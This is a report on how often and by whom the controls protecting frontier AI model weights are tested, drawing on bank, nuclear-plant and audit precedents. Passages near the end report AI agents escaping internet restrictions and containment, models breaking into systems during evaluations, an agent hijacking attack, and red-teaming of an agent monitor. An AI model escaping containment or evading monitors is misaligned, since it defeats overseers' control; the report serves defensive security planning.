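The argument is right about a thief who copies the file quickly and uses it at once, but the developer can start counting the available time earlier, when copying begins. The IAEA counts from the diversion of nuclear material to the finished weapon. For weights, most of the available time is between the first byte copied and the last, and the cap on outbound data determines how long that is. Without a cap, copying may take only minutes, and no test schedule will help. If the cap stretches copying to three years, a developer that tests every 90 days will run 12 tests before the thief finishes. The test interval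 should therefore be well below the time needed to copy a useful part of the weights.

Discovering a theft can also be useful after the thief has taken the weights. Suppose the harm from a stolen model is spread evenly over two years, and people can prevent half of the remaining harm once they know of the theft. Immediate discovery would prevent 50 per cent of the total, discovery after 90 days 44 per cent, and discovery after a year 25 per cent. If the thief does all the harm in the first week, discovery after 90 days prevents none of it, but the developer can still close the route the thief used before the thief returns for the next model.

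The theft of weights is also harder to detect than the diversion of plutonium, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays on the developer's servers. Inspectors can measure the remaining plutonium to look for a shortfall, but a tester who counts the developer's copies of the weights will find them all in place.

### Attacks on EU banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires important banks to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates attackers likely to target the bank. The TIBER-EU framework describes how to run one. DORA began to apply in January 2025, and the European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU the next month to match it, as it announced in *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025). Detailed technical standards took effect in July. In November the central bank published a guide for the largest banks, according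 to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

*DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an online guide from DORA TLPT, gives the timetable for testing banks. A bank must be tested at least once every three years, although its national authority can change the interval. The red team attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks and delivers its report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own report and both sides review the attack together.

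The three-year interval is public, but according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*, the bank's defenders learn of a test only after its active phase. A 12-week attack takes up less than 8 per cent of a three-year cycle, so defenders who spot an intruder have good reason to treat the intrusion as real.

A small control team inside the bank knows about the test early. It has three months after the authority's notification to send a project plan and six months to specify the scope, the National Law Review reports, so someone on the team has plenty of time to tidy up the systems before the attack. For model weights, the developer could agree on the scope and safety rules once a year and let a random draw set the starting date.

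### Mock attacks on US nuclear plants

In force-on-force exercises at US nuclear plants, mock attackers with simulated weapons try to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor, and the guards try to stop them. Before September 2001, the NRC inspected each plant this way about once every eight years, according to its *Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. It now does so every three years, the longest interval the law allows, and plants hold their own exercises in between.

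Unlike the banks' defenders, guards at nuclear plants know that an attack is coming. The NRC gives notice for safety reasons and because the plant needs two sets of guards, one to take part and one to protect the site. Inspectors spend a week planning the exercise and return two weeks later to run it (three weeks later starting in 2027). *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* objected that exercises announced 8 to 12 weeks ahead don't test guards against the speed and surprise that real attackers would have. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* described an exercise in which guards may have done better because information about the scenario had leaked.

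In 2025, the guards' performance was effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The guards expected these attacks, so their success rate against an unexpected one could be lower. The exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't find in the plants' security documents.

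The NRC does use random timing for a test that needs less preparation. Plants test their employees for drugs at random, and a rule that the agency proposed in June 2026 would lower the yearly testing rate for most of them but not for those in critical safety or security jobs (NRC, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). Most tests of access to weights are closer to a drug test than to a mock gun battle. A tester can try to copy a decoy file without a second set of guards, so a developer has less excuse for giving notice.

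The force-on-force programme is also shrinking. Since January 2026, the NRC has run one exercise instead of two at each plant every three years, and watched another that the plant runs itself. NRC staff asked to return to two in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one kind of attack. The commissioners refused in April and allowed plants a larger part in writing the scenarios (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC will stop running exercises and only watch one that the plant conducts.

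Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, according to Habertürk's *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*. The NRC replied that conflicts of interest matter much less once exercises are for learning and nobody passes or fails. That may be true of the incentive to cheat, but a plant that helps plan the attack also knows much of what will happen. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence of how the plant would respond to an attack it didn't help plan.

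The commissioners also lengthened the interval between cybersecurity inspections from two years to three, although cybersecurity accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at plants in 2025. The staff argued that compliance had improved since these inspections began, but admitted that the change could delay the discovery of faults. The longer interval also gives attackers another year to improve between inspections.

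### How fast a result ages

The best public measure of how quickly AI attackers improve comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gives AI models hacking tasks, rates each task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task the models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year and about 200-fold in the three years between tests of an EU bank.

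Newer results suggest faster growth. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the February trend, but AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. The models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so those tasks no longer measure their capabilities clearly. For software work in general, AISI's analysis of METR's data gives a doubling time of about four months when Mythos Preview is included.

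A sixfold increase in the length of tasks an AI system can complete doesn't make a breach six times as likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the system is equally likely to fail in each hour of expert-level work. If it completes one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, its chance of completing an L-hour task is 0.8^L. If it reaches the same success rate on six-hour tasks, that chance rises to 0.8^(L/6).

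| Expert time the breach requires | Chance of success before | Chance after sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% | 98% |
| 12 hours | 7% | 64% |
| 1,000 hours | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The same progress barely changes the chance of an easy breach, makes the 12-hour breach nine times as likely, and leaves the longest one infeasible. A developer rarely knows how many hours its own controls would take to defeat. AISI's simulated company networks also had no active defenders, so models that succeeded there may not succeed on a network where someone responds to alarms. But AISI limited how much computation the models could use on each task, so its results understate what a well-funded attacker could do.

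Test results also go out of date faster for some controls than for others. A result for a hardware data cap goes out of date slowly unless somebody finds a way around the cap. Software with undiscovered flaws, or a filter that looks for disguised data, can become much weaker within months even if nobody changes it, so red teams should retest these more often. If a developer accepts one doubling in the length of tasks attackers can complete between red-team tests, it needs a test about every five months.

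However, attackers' abilities can jump between scheduled tests, even without the release of a new model. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests reviews after important changes as well as periodic ones, but warns that developers and evaluators may disagree about whether a change warrants a review. They can settle this beforehand by naming a specific trigger, such as the first time an AI model completes a certain simulated attack. The developer can then have the new model retry the attacks that failed in the last test, which costs much less than hiring a full red team each time.

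## Who should run the tests, and who should see the results?

Outside testers are more credible than a developer judging its own controls. But they have to learn where the weights are and how the controls might fail, and a thief can bribe, threaten or hack them to get that knowledge.

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of falling under a thief's control. Six outside testers who stay for a year then add a theft risk of about 0.6 per cent, which is 60 times an annual limit of 1 in 10,000. If a theft also needs the approval of a particular second person, who carries the same 1 in 1,000 risk, the testers add only about 6 in a million. A developer can therefore accept outside testers as long as none of them can copy the weights alone. Keeping their visit short helps less than it seems to, because what a tester knows about a weakness stays useful to a thief after the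 tester's login expires, until the developer repairs the weakness.

Outside access has already led to a leak. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers with inadequate protections, and someone published the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure.

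### Five kinds of tester

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Tester | Skill | Independence | Classified threat information | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal security team | knows the systems best, may share the designers' blind spots | low | only if a government briefs it | almost none |
| Internal audit | knows the company, may lack attack skills | medium | only if a government briefs it | low |
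| Hired red team | strong at attacking, has to learn the systems | medium, since it wants to be hired again | usually little | medium |
| Independent auditor | broad, may need security subcontractors | high if someone else pays | usually little | medium to high |
| Government team | strong, but has few people | high, though governments have interests of their own | yes | medium to high |

Classified information matters most for tests that simulate attacks by foreign intelligence agencies. As RAND's interviewees noted, few of these attacks become public, so a private red team has to base its imitation on a small, unrepresentative sample of them. A government team can use methods it has seen in classified cases without telling the developer where it learned them.

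Government teams have already found flaws that a developer missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A team that checked each flaw separately would have reported both as harmless. However, CAISI was testing a product, not the storage of weights.

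### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks how well a company controls its risks, and it reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits of models, the systems around them, and the company's decision-making. Protecting weights belongs to the systems audit, since a well-behaved model can still be copied. Gomez and colleagues expect the findings of systems audits to go out of date at a moderate pace because infrastructure mostly changes through deliberate decisions. That seems right for access lists but too slow for software that attackers are studying.

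Audits of decision-making are cheaper but can miss technical failures. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies. An auditor who read only the policies could have approved them, but Equifax had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function. An in-house team keeps secrets inside the company but may not look independent. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it needs the widest access to sensitive information. They prefer a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company runs the programme and brings in specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors, while the specialists work from the auditors' answers.

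Letting specialists see only written answers wouldn't be enough for weights, because they couldn't tell from those answers whether the cap on outbound data works. The internal auditors could keep the access lists to themselves while the specialists test the cap by trying to send out a decoy.

| Audit frequency | Where Gomez and colleagues would use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| every year | decision-making and stable systems | findings can be out of date for months |
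| every three or six months | the riskiest areas, or after a serious incident | takes staff away from safety and engineering work |
| when something unexpected happens | new risks that the audit plan missed | gives only limited assurance, within 6 to 8 weeks |
| continuously | a supplement to periodic audits | expensive to set up, and someone must check the software |

Six to eight weeks is too long to wait when someone discovers a new flaw like those in PHP, so the security team has to respond itself. The yearly audit can check whether the automated tests ran all year and whether anyone fixed the faults they found.

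### What an outside audit could conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit supports. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies. The last column applies their general descriptions of the levels to model weights.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could say about weight security |
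|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | queries to one AI system, some documents, the company's written statements | the documents show no glaring gap |
| AAL-2 | months, $1 million or more | internal records, samples of logs, interviews across departments | basic controls work in the areas sampled, if the company is honest |
| AAL-3 | several years, several million dollars a year | any system, decision or relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | all important controls work, and most concealment would come to light |
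| AAL-4 | continuous, several million dollars a year | tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | the claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat |

An AAL-1 audit provides almost no evidence about whether model weights could be stolen, because the auditor mainly examines a product through its public interface. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can guard that interface well and leave its weight storage exposed. A company that keeps weights on its researchers' laptops could pass an AAL-1 audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but AAL-2 looks like the lowest level worth having for weight security.

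Even an AAL-2 audit relies on the sampled areas being typical of the rest, and a thief will look for an area that isn't. AAL-3 reduces this problem by letting the auditor examine anything. At AAL-4, auditors would also destroy sample chips to look for tampering, offer rewards to employees who report a theft, and attack the monitoring equipment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested heavily.

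An audit costs little compared with the harm a theft could cause. A $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a $10 billion loss from theft by 1 in 10,000.

### How much access a tester needs

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. Google supported the project. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are the rows and columns that bear most on weights:

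| Access | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Login that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asking the model questions | medium | low | medium | medium |
| reading its internals, including weights | high | high | medium | no rating |
| changing its internals | medium | medium | medium | high |
| the servers and network it runs on | medium | medium | high | high |
| evaluation data and results | no rating | high | medium | no rating |

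The matrix is for outsiders who study a model's behaviour, some of whom need to read the weights. People who test access controls don't need to read them, because they can try to steal decoys instead. They do need access to servers and networks, where stolen and forgotten logins are rated a high risk. The red team that CISA described in 2024 used this kind of opening, left behind by an earlier security test.

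A missing rating does not mean the access is safe. For example, the cell for a forgotten login that can read the weights has no rating, though such a login is plainly a route to theft. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

As safeguards, they also say the developer should supply hardware keys, logins that expire automatically, and workspaces that block all exports. Both sides should agree on staff screening, session logs and the destruction of data afterwards. A tester should also pass a security assessment before getting access, because an attacker could reach the developer's network through the tester's. Small non-profits may find that hard to afford.

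### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this with "employee-like access". Neither programme's published accounts list weight security as a subject.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. SecureBio, another evaluator, reviews the risk of chemical and biological weapons. METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic's August risk report covered misaligned behaviour and automated AI research.

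OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

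Embedded evaluators' work overlaps with weight security when the threat is a model copying itself. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A model that can evade the monitor faces one fewer obstacle to reaching the weights. But there is no published evidence that any embedded evaluator tries to carry a decoy out of the building.

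It is safer for a separate team to run these tests than for the six evaluators to do it, provided the lead auditor sees the team's findings. The evaluators are experts on models but not on guards and networks, and they already have too much to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Giving them a list of weaknesses in the weight storage would also make them more valuable targets for attackers.

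Some of OpenAI's terms would set a bad precedent for that team. Its evaluators have no access to the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. In a test of weight security, such a list could leave out the one employee who approves colleagues' requests without checking them.

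### What hardware can prove to an outsider

Hardware attestation, a chip's signed proof of the software it is running, can give an outsider evidence without a site visit. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the signed proof, so the developer can't reuse an old proof. If independent experts have reviewed the software, the outsider knows that a genuine chip is running the reviewed code, without seeing the weights.

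With confidential computing, reviewed code in a chip's protected memory can take a fingerprint of the weights. An auditor could then confirm that the model in service in June is the one audited in March. The auditor can also test the model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an arrangement on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems outside normal service.

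A developer could use the same method for its outbound data cap. The device that enforces the cap would sign its software fingerprint, its limit and the number of bytes it let out each month. A regulator could add up the totals from every site without seeing the traffic, but the sum would not include bytes that bypassed the device.

Attestation can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists, because it covers only the chips that respond. It would miss a copy on a laptop or a backup drive. Brundage and colleagues also propose tracking how a developer uses all its computing power, which could expose a secret training run. But this wouldn't reveal a copied file stored on a disk, because the file uses no computing power until someone runs it.

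The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip on its way to the data centre, and cannot tell from a valid signature who else holds the key that decrypts the weights. Attestation can therefore save an auditor some work on the servers, but people still have to search for copies and try to steal the weights.

### Who should see the results

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. For weights, even the board can do without some of the details:

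| Reader | What to tell them | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| staff who repair a fault | every step of the route that worked | unrelated faults |
| board | how serious each failure was, how long it lasted, what managers refused to let anyone test | commands, floor plans, names of targeted staff |
| regulator | everything, on the developer's premises | nothing, but it takes no copy away |
| customer that hosts the weights | all findings about its own site | findings about other sites |
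| other customers and the public | the kind of attacker, the team's size and time, the result, the auditor's name | open faults and untested routes |

If a regulator kept reports from every developer, a thief who broke into its office could learn every developer's weaknesses. The regulator could avoid this by reading the reports at each developer's site, but it would then be harder to compare them from year to year. Keeping a digital fingerprint of each report would at least let the regulator check whether the developer had altered it.

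The scope of a test is the hardest part to make public. Leaving out the untested routes overstates the result, but disclosing that the backups weren't tested, for example, could help a thief choose a target. A developer could instead say that the team covered seven of RAND's nine categories of attack. Readers would then know that the test was incomplete, but not where the gaps were.

The developer can describe a failure publicly with much less risk once it has repaired the fault and a second test has confirmed the repair. It should commit to a publication deadline before the first test, because otherwise it may keep delaying publication of an embarrassing failure on the grounds that the repair is unfinished.

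Evaluators can tell readers whether redactions affect their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise. Under the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

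Negotiations over such terms have been tense. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Evaluators with inside access can still publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

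### Lenient testers and narrow scopes

A developer that controls publication can get a clean report without hiring a lenient tester. Suppose four out of five competent teams would copy the decoy. If the developer hires three teams and publishes only failed attacks, it has a 49 per cent chance of having at least one failed attack to report.

Brundage and colleagues suggest registering a test's methods and success criteria before the results are known, as scientists do with experiments. If an outside body kept the register, it could also count the tests that never led to a report. Guards could learn of a test from a public register, so the body should keep each entry sealed until the test is over.

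A developer can also limit the test to systems it expects to pass, such as the training cluster without the backups. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope as they go, and count an unjustified refusal of access against the developer. This would leave the developer more exposed, because it could no longer decide in advance what the auditors will learn.

Payment is harder to fix, because an auditor may hope for more work even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Under rules in other industries, a client threatens an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm that audited six frontier developers and nobody else would get an average of about 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3, though they leave the payment model open.

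Evaluators differ in their financial ties to AI companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. It says that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them, so it still depends on them for continued access.

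Another proposal is to create an official body that inspects the auditors, as the US did for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. The body could repeat an audit to see whether it reaches the same conclusion. But each repeated audit of access controls on model weights lets another team learn the weak points in those controls, so the body should repeat only a small random sample of audits.

Choosing individual testers again sets security against independence. A developer has good reason to reject someone who might be a spy, but the power to do so also lets it reject someone who is too good at finding faults. In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of its evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A government clearance office could vet testers instead. That would be slower and might exclude good foreign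 testers, but the developer would no longer choose who examines it.

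## What would a year of testing look like, and what follows a failed test?

Suppose a developer keeps two models private, each stored in a one-terabyte file. Theft of the first, the dangerous model, would cost the public $10 billion on average. Theft of the second, the commercial model, would cost the company $100 million in lost sales and harm nobody else. The schedule below is an illustration, not an existing standard.

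| Control | Test | Acceptance limit | Timing | Interval, dangerous model | Interval, commercial model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | compare every account with the authorisation list | no account that is off the list | fixed | 8 hours | 8 hours | software |
| Permission checker | plant a stale account | the checker flags it on its next run | random | 1 month | 1 month | internal audit |
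| Two-person approval | send an approver a request with a bad reason | the approver refuses | random | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | internal audit |
| Outbound data cap | send out decoy weights and count the bytes outside | 43 MB a day (dangerous), 128 MB (commercial) | random | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | security team |
| Alarms | set one off and time the response | someone cuts off access within 5 minutes | random | 6 days | 1 month | security team |
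| Buildings | try an expired badge, try to leave with a drive, search desks for copies | no entry, no exit, no unregistered copy | random | 4 months | 1 year | hired testers |
| All routes together | attack by a red team with an employee's login | less than 1 per cent of the decoy gets out | random | 5 months | 1 year | outside red team |
| Whole design | deep review for faults that the other tests miss | no single fault opens two layers | fixed | 1 year | 3 years | independent auditor |

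"Random" means that software picks the dates, with a maximum gap between them. The commercial model's cap applies to its training and storage systems, not to the servers that handle customer requests.

### Where the intervals come from

Most of the intervals come from the square-root formula, which balances the price of a test against the expected loss from faults. The example again assumes that each control fails about once in ten years. While a control is failed, a thief has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of getting past the other layers around the dangerous model, and a 1 in 100 chance for the commercial model, which has fewer layers. The expected loss from a year with a failed control is therefore $10 million for the dangerous model and $1 million for the commercial one.

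| Price of one test | Cheapest interval, dangerous model | Cheapest interval, commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (half a day's work) | 16 days | 52 days |
| $50,000 (25 days' work) | 3.8 months | 12 months |

The tests of approvals and the data cap cost about $1,000 each, and a test of the buildings about $50,000.

If 100 accounts can reach the dangerous model, 1,000 can reach the commercial one, and each run of the software costs $50, the cheapest interval between permission checks is about nine hours for both models. This is because the commercial model has a tenth as much at stake but ten times as many accounts that can go stale. A developer therefore saves nothing on permission checks for a less valuable model if it gives proportionally more people access to it.

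Testing the alarms every six days gives about 60 trials a year. If none fails, the rule of three supports a claim that at least 95 per cent of alarms get a prompt response. The commercial model's alarms are tested monthly, and a year without failures supports a claim of only 78 per cent.

The square-root formula would suggest that the red team attack the dangerous model about once a year, at a price of $480,000. But the formula doesn't account for attackers' progress, so the interval is five months instead. In that time, by AISI's estimate, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete roughly doubles. Attackers of the commercial model improve just as fast, but the developer accepts a year between its tests because it has less to lose.

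The growth rate has been measured, and the developer can measure its own file sizes and transfer speeds. The fault rate, the losses, the prices and the chance of passing the remaining layers are guesses, as is the decision to accept one doubling between attacks. Faults last longer with random timing, which would justify intervals about a fifth shorter than the formula gives, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses. After a year the developer can at least replace the assumed fault rates with its own as-found results.

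### Events that call for an extra test

Some changes should not wait for the next scheduled test. The deadlines in this table are judgements.

| Event | What to test | When |
|---|---|---|
| new copy of the weights, or a new data centre | every control at the new site, and the total cap across all sites | before the weights arrive |
| new interface to the model | requests that it should refuse, and how much data it lets out | before it opens |
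| departure or transfer of someone with access | that person's accounts, badge, keys and devices | the same day |
| serious flaw in software near the weights | every layer that uses the software, before and after the repair | within a day |
| more capable model | attacks that failed last time, now with the new model's help | before staff use it widely |
| incident at another developer | the control that failed there | within a week |

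The last of these has already proved useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. Anthropic then found break-ins by its own models, and the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months.

A more capable model can make a control inadequate even if the control works as it did before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements.

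Tests triggered by announced software flaws will miss some cases. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while attacking their own containment. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Companies running the old version had no announcement to react to, so scheduled attacks are still necessary.

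Existing rules describe such events loosely. The payment-card standard leaves the meaning of "significant change" partly to the company, though it lists changes the company must at least consider, such as new hardware or software in the card network, new paths for card data, and new outside suppliers. Samwald and colleagues include near misses involving similar models among the EU Code's grounds for reassessing a developer's framework, so a near miss at another company can count. They are more concrete about when to evaluate a model's capabilities, and suggest triggers defined by training compute, stage of development or user access. Weight security would benefit from similarly concrete triggers, such as "any new site" or "any update to software that two layers share", because they leave less room for dispute than "significant change".

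### Late tests

The Code's reassessment is due every year or after a triggering event, "whichever is sooner", with no allowance for lateness. US nuclear plants have more leeway. Their standard technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a licence, let a plant run a routine test late by up to 25 per cent of the test interval. A plant that discovers it missed a test has 24 hours or one further interval, whichever is longer, before it must treat the equipment as failed, though it must assess the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours.

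A 25 per cent allowance for late tests would do little harm for faults that arise by themselves. If the buildings are tested after five months instead of four, the share of time a fault leaves them open rises from about 1.7 per cent to 2.1. Allowing a delay of a whole extra interval is too generous when somebody may be trying to get in. A stricter rule for weights would treat a control as failed once the allowance runs out, and restrict access until someone has tested it.

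If managers can postpone random tests, they will want to do so when everyone is busy, and the busiest weeks will become the safest time for a theft. When a test can't go ahead as planned, the software should draw a new date, and the record should show who asked for the delay and why.

### From the failure to the next pass

Suppose a test of the dangerous model's data cap fails, and the decoy leaves at the full speed of a 10-gigabit connection. At that speed, the smallest useful copy of the model, about 62 gigabytes, would take 50 seconds to transfer.

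The security team should disconnect the line at once and investigate afterwards. Staff hesitate to stop expensive work over what may be a false alarm, so deciding the default in advance helps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for alerts about the company's AI agents. If the teams on call can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

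People and machines still have to carry out the rule. When an OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions in September, the automatic stop did not work, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. An uncapped 10-gigabit connection could carry 11 terabytes in that time, so the emergency stop needs its own test.

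Once the line is cut, the team preserves the logs and searches them for real misuse. A failed test shows that the fault existed that day, but not when it began. It may have begun an hour earlier or just after the last passed test, so the control may have been faulty for up to the whole interval between tests, which is two weeks for the cap. If thieves try a control ten times a year at random times, the chance that at least one attempt came while the cap was faulty is about 17 per cent. For a fault in the buildings, where tests are four months apart, it is 71 per cent. A log of changes that nobody could have edited may narrow down when the fault began, for instance by showing that an engineer raised the cap on Tuesday morning.

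The search has to go back to the last valid pass, meaning the last test that could have detected this fault in the control's everyday state. If earlier tests never included the backup line, their passes are no evidence that it was secure, and the period in doubt starts on the day the line opened. The developer also needs logs for that whole period. If it keeps logs for only 30 days and four months are in doubt, it cannot search three of those months. Keeping logs for the full year between deep reviews, plus any allowance for a late review, avoids this.

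Searching past records can reveal a lot. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing the agents' past behaviour in July, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. They found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own isolated environments to reach outside systems, but they did find settings mistakes that models had used. Before the summer, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A search of one session in ten would have a 90% chance of missing a theft that took place in a single session.

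The team then restores the setting and fixes whatever allowed it to be changed. If one engineer could raise the cap alone, resetting it to 43 megabytes doesn't stop another engineer from raising it again.

A re-test should start by repeating the attack that succeeded. OpenAI did something similar with model misbehaviour, replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved inside the company, but with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. A replay shows whether the original hole is closed, so the tester also has to vary the attack, for example by using another account or another route out. The attack that succeeded should then become part of the regular tests. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had given no warning of how severely its models could misbehave, and it added a deliberately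 misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

Controls that share a design, a supplier or an administrator with the failed one need a test too. Anthropic did something similar with its training environments in April, though it was looking for faults in training, not access. It froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments, and required each repaired one to pass a new review before another training run. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false. Requiring a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a warning would be a simple precaution.

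The failure is also evidence about the fault rate. If the cap had been in service for two years, one failure suggests about 0.5 faults a year instead of the assumed 0.1, which shortens the cheapest interval from 16 days to about seven. One failure is weak evidence, but testing too often for a while would cost less than testing too rarely. Reactors with repeated leakage failures return to the normal schedule after two consecutive passes. For the cap, two passes would take only two weeks, so keeping the shorter interval for a year seems more sensible.

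The board should hear about the failure, how long it may have lasted and what a search of the logs found. A failed test is not in itself a theft, since the tester had permission. But if the search finds that someone without permission reached the weights, the EU's five-day reporting deadline begins.

### When a failure should stop training or deployment

A developer can use its risk budget to decide how to respond to a failed test. In the earlier example, the developer allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft a year, expected ten attempts, and built its layers so that each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. When one layer fails, each attempt is more likely to succeed, and the developer uses up its risk budget before the year ends.

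| Independent layers | Chance of theft per attempt with one layer down | Time until the year's budget is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 316 | 28 hours |
| 4 | 1 in 5,600 | 20 days |
| 8 | 1 in 24,000 | 87 days |

A developer with two layers has to stop work at once. A developer with eight can keep working while it repairs the fault, but only if the fault affected a single layer. Nobody knows in the first hours whether it did, so it is safer to stop first and resume once tests have shown that the other layers hold. If the buildings are tested every four months, a fault there lasts two months on average before it is found. The table shows that by then a developer with four layers will have used up three years' budget.

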